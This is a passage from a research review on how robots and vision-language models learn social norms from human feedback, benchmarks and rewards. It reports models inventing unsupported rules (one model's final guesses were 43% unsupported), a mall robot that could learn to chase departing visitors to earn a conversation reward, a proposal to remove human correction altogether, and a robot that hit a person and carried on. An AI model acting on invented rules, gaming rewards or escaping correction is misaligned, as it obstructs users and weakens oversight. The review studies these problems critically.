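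In games between programs, the program based on the principles outscored all those that imitated people. Programs that imitated only the best human rounds did even worse than those that imitated every round. Yang and colleagues suggest that the programs limited to the best rounds never learned to recover from a bad start. A robot that watched only courteous pedestrians might have the same weakness when somebody blocked its way.

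Yang and colleagues conclude that imitating trajectories can't recover the logic of human coordination. That conclusion is too strong, because the successful program could draw on what the language model had already learned, while the imitators learned only from the recorded games. Much of its advantage over the unguided model also seems to have come from avoiding collisions. When the programs played with people, the one based on the principles scored nearly four times as much in total as the unguided one, but only 12% more than one whose instructions put avoiding collisions first.

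It is also doubtful that the principles are norms. They are good ways for two players to score points under the researchers' rules, but the experiment gave no evidence that players demanded them of each other. To find out whether people object to an action, a robot needs to see how they react when somebody does it.

### Turning a face into a reward

When people frown or nod without meaning to teach a robot, it can still use their reactions, called implicit feedback, as evidence. Cui, Zhang and colleagues tried to convert such reactions into rewards in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). Since a smile can mean satisfaction, amusement or frustration, they trained a program on the faces of people whose wishes they knew, rather than assigning meanings to expressions in advance.

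The researchers had 17 people watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on its score, so the researchers could assume they wanted it to do well. The participants knew that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi or react to it.

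Software measured the movements of each person's face and head 30 times a second. A neural network used a stretch of video around each event to estimate the probability that the taxi had just received +6, −1 or −5. The stretch extended past the event because many reactions come late. Researchers could later apply the network to a different task because it received data about the person's face but not the game.

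The taxi had to learn which kind of object was worth which reward. There are six ways to match three kinds of object to three rewards, and the program began by treating them as equally likely. Suppose the taxi hits the same kind of object three times, and each time the network reads the person's face as 50% likely to be a response to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5. After one reading, the probability that the object is worth +6 is only 50%, but after three it rises to 78% if the program treats the reactions as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

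Six of the researchers tried the same task themselves. They watched the participants' faces alongside a version of the game that disguised the objects, then ranked the objects by value. Their average scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is the correct order, 0 is the average result of guessing and −1 is the reverse order. Although the faces contained useful information, only one of the six did significantly better than chance.

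The network did better than chance on new recordings of the people it had learned from. In a live test with ten other people, the taxi used their reactions to update its behaviour as it drove. It earned more than a random driver would have in nine of the ten sessions. In seven sessions, the program ended up most confident in a set of rewards that would lead to the best driving.

Cui and colleagues also applied the network to the reactions of people watching a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. They averaged several people's reactions to each of eight performances, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one. This is encouraging for a network trained on a taxi game, but a robot at a patient's door usually has only one person's reactions to go on.

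The participants sat in a quiet room and only had to watch, whereas nurses have other work, and their frowns may concern a phone call or a colleague. A larger problem for learning norms is that the experiment used pay to determine what participants wanted. If nurses earned a bonus for quick deliveries, they might smile when the robot entered without knocking. To train a similar network to recognise disapproval of norm violations, researchers would need recordings of people reacting to actions already labelled as violations, so they would have to know the norms for at least the training examples.

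### Reactions that fade

*REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) contains about 17 hours of recordings of people who interacted with a robot and also rated it, so researchers can compare each person's expressions with their deliberate judgements. The recordings come from two experiments. In one, 72 people played the video game Space Invaders with a Nao robot and pressed keys to give it feedback. In the other, a small robot called Shutter photographed 40 people, told jokes, changed its pose, and asked them to smile or relax.

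Nao and the human player each defended one side of the screen. In the third and fourth games, Nao crossed over to help three times per game. People's faces moved significantly more during the first of these visits than during the last, although Nao offered the same kind of help. With Shutter, people became slightly less expressive over the session's 24 actions, but more expressive within each series of four actions that led up to a photograph. The decline over the session was statistically significant but accounted for little of the variation in expressiveness.

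A robot that treated a smaller smile as a lower reward might rate its help as worse when the person had only got used to it. The teacher's fading praise for knocking caused a similar problem, but TAMER could ignore her silences, whereas a face produces data continuously. Candon and colleagues suggest that programs should consider the history of an interaction instead of judging each short clip separately.

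In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) later used people's nonverbal reactions to predict their preferences more accurately. She also proposed a way for a robot to learn by combining explicit feedback with the physical actions people take while working with it. For example, if a nurse moves a tray that the robot has just put down, the robot could treat this as evidence that she wanted the tray elsewhere, though that might be only her personal preference.

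### Forty-three mistakes by a coffee robot

Outside the laboratory, people can leave, look at their phones or talk to each other. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, placed an autonomous coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. People ordered on a touchscreen, and no experimenter stood by. The researchers programmed the robot to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup or failing to press the button, and it also made unplanned ones. They recorded 39 visits by 49 people, alone or in groups, with 43 errors in all.

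People visibly reacted to 42 of the errors. In 25 of those cases, they also volunteered information beyond the fact that something had gone wrong. One person suggested a cause: "I think it didn't press hard enough so it didn't puncture the pod." Some reactions became more informative as the consequences of an error unfolded. When the robot dropped a capsule, someone first said "Oh no" and later explained that the robot couldn't brew coffee without one.

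People were much more likely to explain an error when they were with others. Groups volunteered information after 22 of 23 errors, while people on their own did so after 3 of 20. A person alone has nobody to tell except a robot that gives no sign of listening. If the medication robot disturbs a patient who is alone at night, the patient will therefore probably say very little about what it did wrong.

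The visible reactions were also hard to interpret. The table shows how often some of them followed an error, and how often they occurred in the rest of a visit:

| Reaction | After an error (% of errors) | Otherwise (% of visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Leaning in | 47 | 41 |
| Physically helping the robot | 44 | 0 |
| Laughing | 35 | 33 |
| Looking shocked | 23 | 3 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |

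The two columns count different things, so small differences between them mean little. Still, smiling and laughing were clearly poor signs of whether the robot had made a mistake. A grimace was a much better sign, but a robot that relied on grimaces would have missed about four in five errors. Physical help was common and distinctive, but the robot couldn't recognise it, and some people caused further errors by helping in the wrong way.

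Delay is another obstacle. People reacted an average of 18.8 seconds after the error first became visible on the video, but the delays varied widely (standard deviation 36.6 seconds). Knox and Stone used a window of under a second for TAMER. In the hallway, that window would often have linked a reaction to whatever the robot was doing many seconds after its mistake.

People also reacted to things that weren't errors. The robot used two cups for each drink so the outer one would protect people's hands, and some participants thought this was a mistake. A robot that learned to avoid surprising them would have served drinks in cups that were too hot. Others smiled or gave a thumbs-up when the robot succeeded at a step it had previously got wrong. Like the people who trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog, they were judging the robot against what they had come to expect from it.

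The coffee robot did not learn from these reactions, and its errors were practical failures rather than violations of norms. Dropping a capsule is an obvious mistake that people can discuss without embarrassing anyone. But they might hide their annoyance at a robot that interrupts them, especially in front of a patient. Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reactions that several members of a group share. This could help with norms too, though one person's reaction can also trigger another's.

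### Three definitions of a good conversation

A robot can record something simple, such as whether a person keeps talking to it, instead of interpreting the person's reaction. Companies already collect measures like this for other products, and such measures are easy to convert into rewards. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested what a robot in a Japanese shopping mall would learn from three of them.

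The robot, Sota, is 28 centimetres tall and has a childlike appearance. It stood next to the mall's floor map, greeted people who came near, gave directions and chatted, using a large language model to produce its replies. The learning program controlled only how Sota spoke. It chose a slow, normal or fast voice and told the language model to give either concise or detailed answers, which made six settings in all. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, the researchers gave the program one of three definitions of success:

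- **High rating:** the visitor rated their satisfaction at 6 or 7 out of 7.
- **Closure:** the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye.
- **Two turns:** the visitor and the robot each spoke at least twice.

Song and colleagues counted a conversation as successful on ratings only if the visitor gave it at least a 6, because visitors in their earlier field studies had rated generously and counting a 5 would have made most conversations successful. Three of the researchers watched each encounter live and decided by majority whether it had succeeded on closure and two turns.

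The program treated the choice of setting as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to divide her money between trying different slot machines with unknown odds and playing the one that has paid best so far. The program chose one setting for a whole conversation, received 1 for success or 0 for failure, and moved on to the next visitor. Unlike a full reinforcement learning program, it didn't model how one action changes the next situation.

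Song and colleagues used a method called Thompson sampling. For each setting, the program keeps a count of successes, a, and a count of failures, b, both of which commonly start at 1. The counts define a range of plausible success rates, which mathematicians call a Beta distribution. Before each conversation, the program draws one random value for each setting:

θ ~ Beta(a, b)

It then uses the setting with the highest value and adds the result to that setting's counts.

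Suppose one setting has succeeded in 60 of 100 conversations and another in three of five. The random values the program draws for the first will nearly all be close to 0.6, while those for the second will vary much more because they are based on only five conversations. The second setting will get the higher value a little under half the time, so the program will keep trying it until there is enough evidence to favour one setting over the other.

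Under each definition of success, the researchers planned 30 starting conversations, five per setting, and then 450 in which the program chose for itself. Some data went missing in the two-turn condition, which left 467 conversations instead of 480. The table gives each setting's success rate and the number of conversations in which the robot used it:

| Setting | High rating | Closure | Two turns |
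|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% of 44 | 33.3% of 96 | 59.6% of 198 |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% of 39 | 0% of 9 | 25.0% of 8 |
| Normal, concise | 63.3% of 98 | 39.2% of 148 | 55.6% of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 60.8% of 240 | 36.2% of 105 | 50.0% of 18 |
| Fast, concise | 37.5% of 16 | 38.6% of 114 | 44.4% of 27 |
| Fast, detailed | 55.8% of 43 | 0% of 8 | 59.8% of 117 |

When success meant a high rating, the robot mostly spoke at normal speed and gave detailed answers, although concise answers were slightly ahead by the end. When success meant closure, it most often spoke at normal speed and gave concise answers. When success meant two turns, it favoured slow, concise speech, followed by fast, detailed speech. Song and colleagues suggest that visitors were most satisfied with a familiar pace, that short answers helped people finish their business, and that slow speech gave them time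 to ask questions.

They also annotated the videos to see whether the situation mattered. In the two-turn condition, for example, normal, detailed speech and fast, concise speech both did worse relative to slow, concise speech when bystanders were nearby. Some combinations of setting and situation were too rare to analyse, so these results are tentative. But they point to a limitation of the learning program that would be serious in a norm learner. The program ignored the situation and looked for the setting that worked best for visitors in general.

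### Did the rewards really teach different lessons?

The title of the mall study says that what you reward is what you learn. This is clearly right in principle, since a program rewarded differently tends to choose different actions. But the experiment gives weaker evidence for the particular lessons in the table than Song and colleagues suggest.

Many of the differences between settings are small. In the closure condition, four settings had success rates between 33% and 39%, and with around 100 conversations each, chance could easily change their order. The two settings that never achieved closure had only eight and nine conversations, including the five failures that each had at the start. Song and colleagues say that detailed answers probably made conversations too long to end neatly, but the normal, detailed setting reached closure 36.2% of the time. The researchers also ran each definition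 of success only once, with different visitors and sometimes on different floors of the mall, so a second run with the same definition might have favoured a different setting.

An additional run, reported in an appendix, strengthens this doubt. The robot chose its settings at random for 450 conversations. It achieved high ratings 58.0% of the time, closure 36.9% of the time and two turns 57.8% of the time, compared with 57.3%, 35.8% and 57.0% for the learning robot. In the random run, the two fast settings did best by all three definitions of success, and the fast, detailed setting, which had never reached closure in the main experiment, did so 47.3% of the time.

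Song and colleagues reject comparing the random run with the others because it took place mainly on holidays and the others mostly on weekdays. The comparison can't show whether learning helped, but the random run suggests that the mix of visitors may have affected the best way to speak as much as the choice of reward did. A better test would have assigned the reward definitions at random, on the same days and floors, and repeated each one.

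### Attention without appropriateness

Even with perfect data, none of the three rewards would have measured whether the robot behaved appropriately. The problem is clearest with the two-turn reward. If a visitor can't understand Sota and asks it to repeat itself, the interaction counts as a success because the visitor has taken a second turn. Someone who gets clear directions after one question and leaves to catch a train is recorded as a failure. On a hospital ward, the same reward would encourage a robot to stay with a patient who is tired but too polite to end the conversation.

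Closure looks closer to a norm, because people generally expect each other to say goodbye. But the reward depends partly on the visitor's manners. A polite visitor may thank a robot that wasted her time, and a happy child may leave without saying anything.

Ratings at least record an opinion, and a robot that people find rude will probably get lower ones. But people can be satisfied with inappropriate behavior. A patient might be delighted with a robot that gossips about the person in the next bed. Ratings also come only from people who stay to give them, which leaves out those who avoided the robot and shop workers who had to listen to it for eight hours a day, even though norms about noise in public places exist partly for their benefit.

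Holding people's attention can be a reasonable sign that a robot is behaving appropriately, because people tend to walk away from behaviour that bothers them if they are free to go. This measure fails when the harm falls on somebody outside the conversation, when people stay out of politeness, or when they stay because the robot is doing something outrageous.

In the mall, the robot had little opportunity to exploit these gaps because its program could choose only among six ways of speaking, all of which the researchers had tried before the experiment and agreed were natural and safe. If the choices had included calling after visitors who walked away, Sota might have learned to do it from the reward for two turns.

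## Do large pretrained models still need to learn norms from people?

In the mall, the learning program chose only how fast Sota spoke and how much detail it gave. A large language model supplied the sentences, and it had processed many greetings and directions before the robot met any visitors. Designers can now let a vision-language model (VLM), a large pretrained model that takes in images as well as text, choose what a robot does as well as what it says. A nurse would not have to teach such a robot that people knock on bedroom doors.

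Whether a large pretrained model still has to learn norms from people depends on what the ward needs from it. To knock on a bedroom door, the model only has to recall a familiar norm. But suppose the staff stop knocking after ten at night so that patients can sleep. If the ward manager writes this in the robot's instructions, the model has to follow a stated norm that goes against common manners. If nobody mentions it, the model has to infer the norm from how the night staff behave and what they object to. A model can be good at recalling and following norms but poor at inferring them.

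### From a picture to a knock

A VLM produces text, so engineers give it a list of commands and a program that turns each command into movement. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs this way on a simulated household robot. At each turn, the model receives a 360-degree picture from the robot's head, along with the time, the room, what the robot is holding and anything people have just said. It writes a line or two of reasoning, then issues commands such as "knock", "pick up", "hand over" or "say". The simulator carries them out or rejects them with a reason, such as an object being out of reach. The model then gets a new picture and chooses again. Its instructions include the household's rules from the start, and it can search stored facts from earlier in the week.

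With this arrangement, a model can get the norm right and still fail. In one episode, Gemma 4 26B, a small model, wrote a polite refusal to discuss one resident's plans with another but never issued the "say" command, so the second resident heard nothing. Kim and colleagues measured how much the connecting software matters by removing most of it from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. With a bare interface, the model passed 46.2% of the episodes in three households. Clearer commands raised this to 67.0%, and a searchable memory and better instructions raised it to 79.5%. Because the model was the same throughout, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it hasn't learned the norms.

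A physical robot has more ways to fail. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) includes a first-hand account from someone who asked a robot for information about a conference. While they stood close to scroll through its tablet, the robot hit them while gesturing and carried on without acknowledging it. A VLM controlling a robot could apologise for such a blow only if the robot's sensors detected it and the software passed that information to the model.

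### Rules that somebody has stated

LUDIUS contains 750 scored episodes in six editions, each of which covers a simulated week. Three editions follow ordinary households: an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. The others concentrate on requests that affect several people, on safety, and on local norms. The table gives the percentage of episodes that each of the leading models passed, with the older GPT-4o for comparison:

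| Model | All six editions | Local norms | Several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5 | 85 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0 | 87 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3 | 82 | 71 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1 | 87 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0 | 77 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9 | 78 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 37 | 13 |

To pass an episode about norms, the robot has to finish its errand as well as follow the rule, so it can't pass by doing nothing. One rule requires the robot to knock and get permission before entering a closed private room. A resident then sends it to ask someone in such a room about dinner. The robot passes if it knocks, asks to come in and, when the person says no, asks its question from the doorway. This is very similar to the medication robot's problem, except that the model is given the rule.

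The edition on local norms follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, with rules such as serving elders before children. A model might pass by recalling Korean customs and ignoring the family's instructions, so Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by putting children before elders. Seven models had passed these episodes under the original rules in 57 cases, and in 56 of those the same model also passed under the reversed rule. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, handed an elder an item with one hand or both, depending on the rule. The one failure came when Gemini 4 Argon used up its budget of calls searching its memory, which gives no reason to think it preferred the old custom.

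These 57 cases leave out 20 that the models had failed or that Kim and colleagues excluded for other reasons, so 56 out of 57 overstates how often a model would follow an unusual rule. But this selection can't explain why the models did so well after the reversal. If they had been relying on custom, they would have kept serving the elders first and failed most of the reversed episodes. The result is good evidence that the best current models can follow a clear local rule even when it contradicts what people usually do. It is much weaker evidence about older models, since only one of the 57 cases came from GPT-4o.

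### When the household disagrees

Every model did worst in the edition about several people, although GPT-6 Astra's score there was only a point below its score for safety. An episode from the married couple's week shows why such situations are difficult. Margaret has told the robot in confidence that an old friend plans to stay. Her husband Arthur asks whether a friend is coming, and he wants the blue guest towel ready if so and put away if not. Either action would answer his question. GPT-6 Astra suggested that he check with Margaret and left the towel where it was. GPT-4o got the towel ready, and another model said it knew of no visit and put the towel away.

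All these models have probably learned the norm that people should keep secrets. It is harder for them to notice that a request about a towel involves a secret. The best models from six developers had an average pass rate of 87.4% for remembering people's preferences and histories, but 66.1% for keeping track of what each person knows or believes.

Kim and colleagues designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome, which rules out cases where reasonable people would want different things. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) collects 8,707 such cases, each with a computer-generated image and several possible actions. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears, and the robot could clean the slippery floor or try to comfort her. The study tested ten VLMs used in robotics, most of them small and none of them frontier models. When the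 choice was left to them, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to pass over actions that protected privacy.

Han and colleagues then told the models which value to put first. When that value matched a model's usual choice, the model picked a suitable action between 65% and 80% of the time. When it didn't, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%, compared with about 20% for choosing at random. This was partly because models misidentified which value an action served. Even when they identified it correctly, they chose a suitable action in only 16% to 29% of the conflicting cases.

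This looks like the opposite of the Seollal result, but the models were much weaker, and a value such as "privacy" is vaguer than a norm such as "serve children before elders". When Han and colleagues replaced the broad values with descriptions specific to the scene, such as protecting an item labelled for someone with an allergy, all ten models did better in the conflicting cases. But none scored above 31.2%, so vague instructions explain only part of the failure.

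Training helped far more. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), one of the smallest models went from 18.0% to 77.8% in the conflicting cases. But language models had written the labels it learned to match, as well as the scenes and the residents' imagined reactions. On a separate set of questions about values, the same training raised its accuracy only from 48.0% to 53.5%.

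### Rules that nobody states

The newcomer in Li and colleagues' NormGym gets no rule to follow. NormGym has no robots, only a grid on which the newcomer and between five and nine scripted characters move between counters, seats and doors. Its 50 arbitrary norms fall into four families:

| Family | Example of a norm | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everyone leaves by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 |
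| Procedure | Nobody moves on odd-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 |
| Coordination | The queue at the counter zigzags | 66.7 | 20.8 |
| Allocation | The colour of your shirt decides which door you use | 30.3 | 48.5 |

The percentages measure joint success, which means completing the whole task without a violation. During the 200 learning steps, the model writes down its current guess about the norm after every move, and it carries the last guess into the test. Li and colleagues made the shortest route in every test episode break the norm, so a model can't comply by luck. A violation also loses 20 points, as many as the whole task earns, so a model gains nothing by breaking the norm.

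Over all 50 norms, the joint success rate was 55.3% for Claude Opus 5, 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so getting around the grid was not the main obstacle. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose to 90.7%. The model, the grid and the norms were the same in both conditions, which makes this comparison the clearest evidence that following a norm and inferring it are separate abilities.

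If someone can state a norm in a sentence, a frontier model mostly just needs to be given that sentence. Ward staff would then need to give the robot much less praise and criticism. But an experienced nurse who knows when to knock may never have put her rule into words, and if she hasn't noticed that she follows it, she can't write it down for the model.

Li and colleagues also report a human score of 88%, which they collected to check that people could solve the tasks. It shows that they could, but not that the average person beats Claude Opus 5. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a set of 25, so each norm got about four attempts, and the researchers counted only the best, which inflates the score a great deal. If each attempt simply passed or failed, with a 41% chance of passing, the best of four would pass 88% of the time.

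### Learning by getting it wrong

The models' written guesses improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after someone else broke it, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. Most of the progress came in the first 50 of the 200 steps, although the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned for the rest. The human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on a mixture of that and their own mistakes.

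In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that characters must keep a minimum distance from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, other characters broke this supposed rule 173 times without being sanctioned, but the model dropped the rule only after it received a sanction itself.

NormGym sanctions every violation, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to refute the belief. The model might have been allowing for lax enforcement, as a newcomer to a real ward should. But even if each violation had only a one in ten chance of being sanctioned, independent of the others, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be about one in 80 million. The belief would have been reasonable to keep only if sanctions were as rare as one in a hundred, which would raise that chance to 18%.

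A robot that learns little from watching people would adapt poorly to a hospital night shift. It could spend a week watching nurses enter rooms without knocking and still learn little about the norm. To learn it, the robot would have to knock, wake a patient and get a complaint.

But the models did more than copy what others did. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the scripted characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. In one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and giving way, and missed that the community had forbidden the use of a door. This is the same problem as telling the queue from the ice cream on the beach, and a strong model mostly solved it, though only on norms it had already solved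 perfectly without the added habit.

The models also invented rules. Claude Opus 5 often finished with four or more rules, and an analysis classed 43% of its final guesses as unsupported by the real norm. For example, after learning that the queue at the counter bent to the left, it added an exit route and several areas that people had to keep out of. The joint success score doesn't reflect these inventions unless they stop the model from finishing its task. On a ward, a robot that avoided half the corridor because of an imaginary rule would be a nuisance, and nobody would know why it was doing it.

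Li and colleagues tried to train the missing ability into a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which belonged to the same four families. The best training had the model both choose permissible actions and judge whether other characters' moves broke the norm. It raised joint success from zero to 13.7%, or seven of 51 test episodes (three per norm). It also raised the share of goals the model completed from 23.5% to 44.1%, so some of the improvement may come from better navigation. The trained model still hardly ever revised its guess because of what others did. A larger model might gain more, but Li and colleagues didn't train one.

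Kim and colleagues got a similar result with a different small model. They trained it on about half a million examples, most of them of robots in social situations, and its score on LUDIUS rose from 26.8% to 52.9%. Most of the gain came from the model carrying out its decisions properly, and its judgement improved much less.

### Residents who always react

A community that puts a red X over every offender is easier to learn from than a hospital. Wang and colleagues asked 60 people to supervise a robot as it picked up and placed objects, and to correct it when they thought it necessary. People tended to withhold corrections that an incompetent robot needed, and they were more likely to give a highly competent robot corrections it didn't need. If nurses do the same, a clumsy new robot will get too few corrections when it has most to learn. This would be especially damaging for a model that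 learns mainly from sanctions against itself. The same model would therefore probably score below its 55.3% in NormGym if it had to infer a norm from real people.

The residents in LUDIUS are also unusually cooperative. Another language model plays them, usually by choosing from reactions that Kim and colleagues prepared in advance. In runs with two of the leading models, 84% of the residents' responses came from this list. The language model playing them improvised another 10% and stayed silent for the rest. Improvisation barely affected the scores, changing the result of only six episodes in 1,500, but real residents might react differently. The simulated residents also speak one complete remark at a time, with their names attached, and the clock stops while the robot thinks.

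LUDIUS is also limited as a test of learning because, before each episode, the robot receives a record of the week in which it has always behaved correctly, whatever it really did. This lets researchers score each episode separately, but it also means that nobody stays annoyed about the robot's earlier mistakes, and the robot can't improve by remembering them. It can still respond to a correction within an episode, and models passed close to nine in ten of the episodes in which somebody changed or withdrew a request halfway through. But a robot can respond to "stop, I don't drink that anymore" without working out a rule for next time.

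Using models to stand in for people might also hide how much people disagree. *InterSocialBench* (2026) compared the actions that people and language models preferred for a companion robot. The two sets of preferences differed in diversity, even when the comparison used equal numbers of responses. A robot that learned only from simulated residents could therefore misjudge how widely a household shares a norm.

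One alternative is to use recordings of real people. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (2025) gives a model the images and conversation from a real person's session with Jibo, a small tabletop robot, and asks what Jibo should have done instead of making a social error. The people's reactions are genuine, but they are responding to what Jibo did, so the recording can't show how they would have taken the model's suggestion.

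Using models as judges is less of a problem for the main results. In NormGym, a program checks every move against the norm, so joint success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In LUDIUS's three household editions, the simulator's records alone determine the result of 272 of the 450 episodes, for instance by showing who is holding a cup at the end. A language model judges the rest, wholly or partly. When three people independently scored 50 of the items it had judged, its judgments matched the majority's on 46. But these people were checking whether the robot met the written criteria, and other households might have wanted different ones.

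The findings about what NormGym's models believed are less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol rated those beliefs, including its own, and also sorted the rules into real and invented ones. Thirty people reviewed 300 of its accuracy ratings. They agreed with 70% and disagreed with 14%, but they saw each rating and the reasons for it before judging it, which probably made them more inclined to agree.

### Who corrects the robot?

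*The Robot's Inner Critic* (2026) proposes leaving people out altogether, arguing that a robot that depends on their corrections can't be fully autonomous. A VLM replaces the human critic. It reviews the robot's behaviour and points out what looks awkward, and the robot revises its movements. This is a sensible way to improve a wave or a round of applause, because those gestures mean much the same almost everywhere. But it would fail with the ward's night rule, because a VLM that has learned only common manners would wrongly correct the robot for going in without knocking.

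People would have to supply that correction. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested a way for a robot arm to use what they say. Participants watched a simulated arm and typed corrections. After each one, the program updated its estimate of the reward function, so the arm's next movement reflected all the corrections so far. The researchers kept people away from the physical arm because some of the methods they were comparing made it move erratically. They later trained the physical arm on the same corrections, together with expert demonstrations, and report that it had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

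This is encouraging, because typed remarks are often imprecise. But the researchers had decided in advance what the participants should want, and these were preferences about how the arm moved rather than norms that a community demanded. The physical arm also learned after the participants had finished, so nobody had to decide whether to correct a real robot in front of a sleeping patient.

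## How do people respond when a robot learns, fails or breaks a norm?

A nurse who keeps correcting the medication robot also forms an opinion of it, and that opinion affects what the robot can learn. Chi and Malle found that trust helps guide people's choice of teaching method. If the nurse stops trusting the robot altogether, she will probably carry the medication herself and stop teaching the robot.

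People's responses to a robot include trust, liking, engagement and compliance. Trust is the expectation that the robot will do what it should. Liking means finding it pleasant, engagement is how much attention and effort a person gives it, and compliance means doing what it asks or advises. People often show one of these responses without another. A patient may love chatting with the robot but check the label on everything it brings, and a nurse in a hurry may follow its advice without trusting it much.

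*Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) divides trust in a robot into trust that it is reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. The study used 798 participants and 32 experimental conditions to test whether people gain and lose these kinds of trust differently. The distinction matters when a robot breaks a norm. A nurse may doubt a robot's ability if it drops a tray, but if it reads out a patient's diagnosis in the corridor, she may still think it capable and not want it near patients.

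### Does teaching a robot build trust in it?

In *People Dynamically Update Trust When Interactively Teaching Robots* (2023), Chi and Malle had 220 people teach a simulated robot over 15 trials. Participants' trust followed the robot's progress from trial to trial, so they were not relying only on a first impression. But the study can't show whether teaching affected their trust, because people who only watched the robot improve might have come to trust it just as much.

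An earlier experiment suggests that teaching can even reduce trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied a program without a body that supposedly found human faces in photographs. The researchers had drawn the boxes around the faces by hand, including the mistakes. The analysis covered 153 people, who checked three rounds of 30 images online.

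One group corrected the program's mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told them the program would learn from these corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did. The other group only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end. Within each group, some people saw the program's accuracy rise from 70% to 90%, some saw it stay at 80%, and some saw it fall from 90% to 70%. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in 90 images.

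Honeycutt and colleagues expected people who corrected a program to trust it more if it improved and less if it didn't, just as people trust a team leader more when the leader considers their opinions and less when the leader asks for them and then ignores them. But the people who made corrections trusted the program less whether or not it improved, and also thought it was less accurate. The effects were modest, with corrections accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

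Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes more time and effort than agreeing with a correct answer, so people remember the mistakes better. They may also have found the work annoying. Both groups had to judge every image, so overlooked errors are unlikely to explain the difference between them. However, only the people making corrections had to wait between rounds, and only they had been promised that the program would learn. With about 25 people in each of the six versions of the experiment, the researchers could also have missed a moderate benefit from seeing the program improve.

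Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual robot interactively or to supervise it. The robot was learning to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting, and over 15 trials it went from making many mistakes to making almost none. The interactive teachers lost less trust in the robot after its early mistakes than the supervisors did. They also came to trust it more with additional tasks, and gave themselves more of the credit for its improvement. This was true even when the robot learned slowly.

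The two results may differ because Chi and Malle's robot became nearly perfect, whereas even the improving face program still got one image in ten wrong in its last round. It may also matter that people could follow the robot's progress trial by trial, but had to get through 30 images and then wait before they could see any effect of their corrections to the face program.

Taking credit for the robot's success could also have made the teachers more generous, since they may have seen its early mistakes as a normal stage of learning. But this can't be the whole explanation. In Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the program improve were more confident that it was using their corrections properly than people whose program stayed the same, yet they didn't trust it significantly more.

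Another possibility is that redrawing boxes felt like cleaning up after a machine, while teaching a robot to behave felt like helping it develop. To test this, researchers could keep the robot and its progress the same and vary how much work each correction takes. Until someone does, a hospital can most safely conclude that teaching can build trust if the robot improves visibly and corrections are easy to make. For example, a nurse could say "knock first" and see the robot do it on the next delivery, instead of filling in a form about its mistakes after her shift.

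But more trust isn't always better. Chi and Malle controlled the robot's progress, so its teachers probably deserved little of the credit they took. If people felt the same way about a real robot, a nurse might trust it more than its behaviour justified because she had trained it, and check its work less carefully than a colleague who had only watched.

### When a robot forgets

A robot that really learns can also get worse. In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues had 40 students each teach Fetch, a one-armed robot on a wheeled base, over five sessions. Students put household objects on a table, entered the objects' names on a screen, and later asked the robot to point to them. They taught it to recognise objects rather than follow norms, but the experiment shows how people respond when a robot forgets something they taught it.

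Half of the students taught a robot whose neural network trained only on the objects from the current session. This training changes the connections that store earlier lessons, so the network tends to forget old objects as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The other half taught a robot with a program designed to avoid this. The program turned each image into a list of numbers, grouped similar images of an object together, and stored the centre of each group. To identify an object, it chose a name by a vote among the stored centres closest to the new image. Learning about a mug added new centres without changing those for a spoon.

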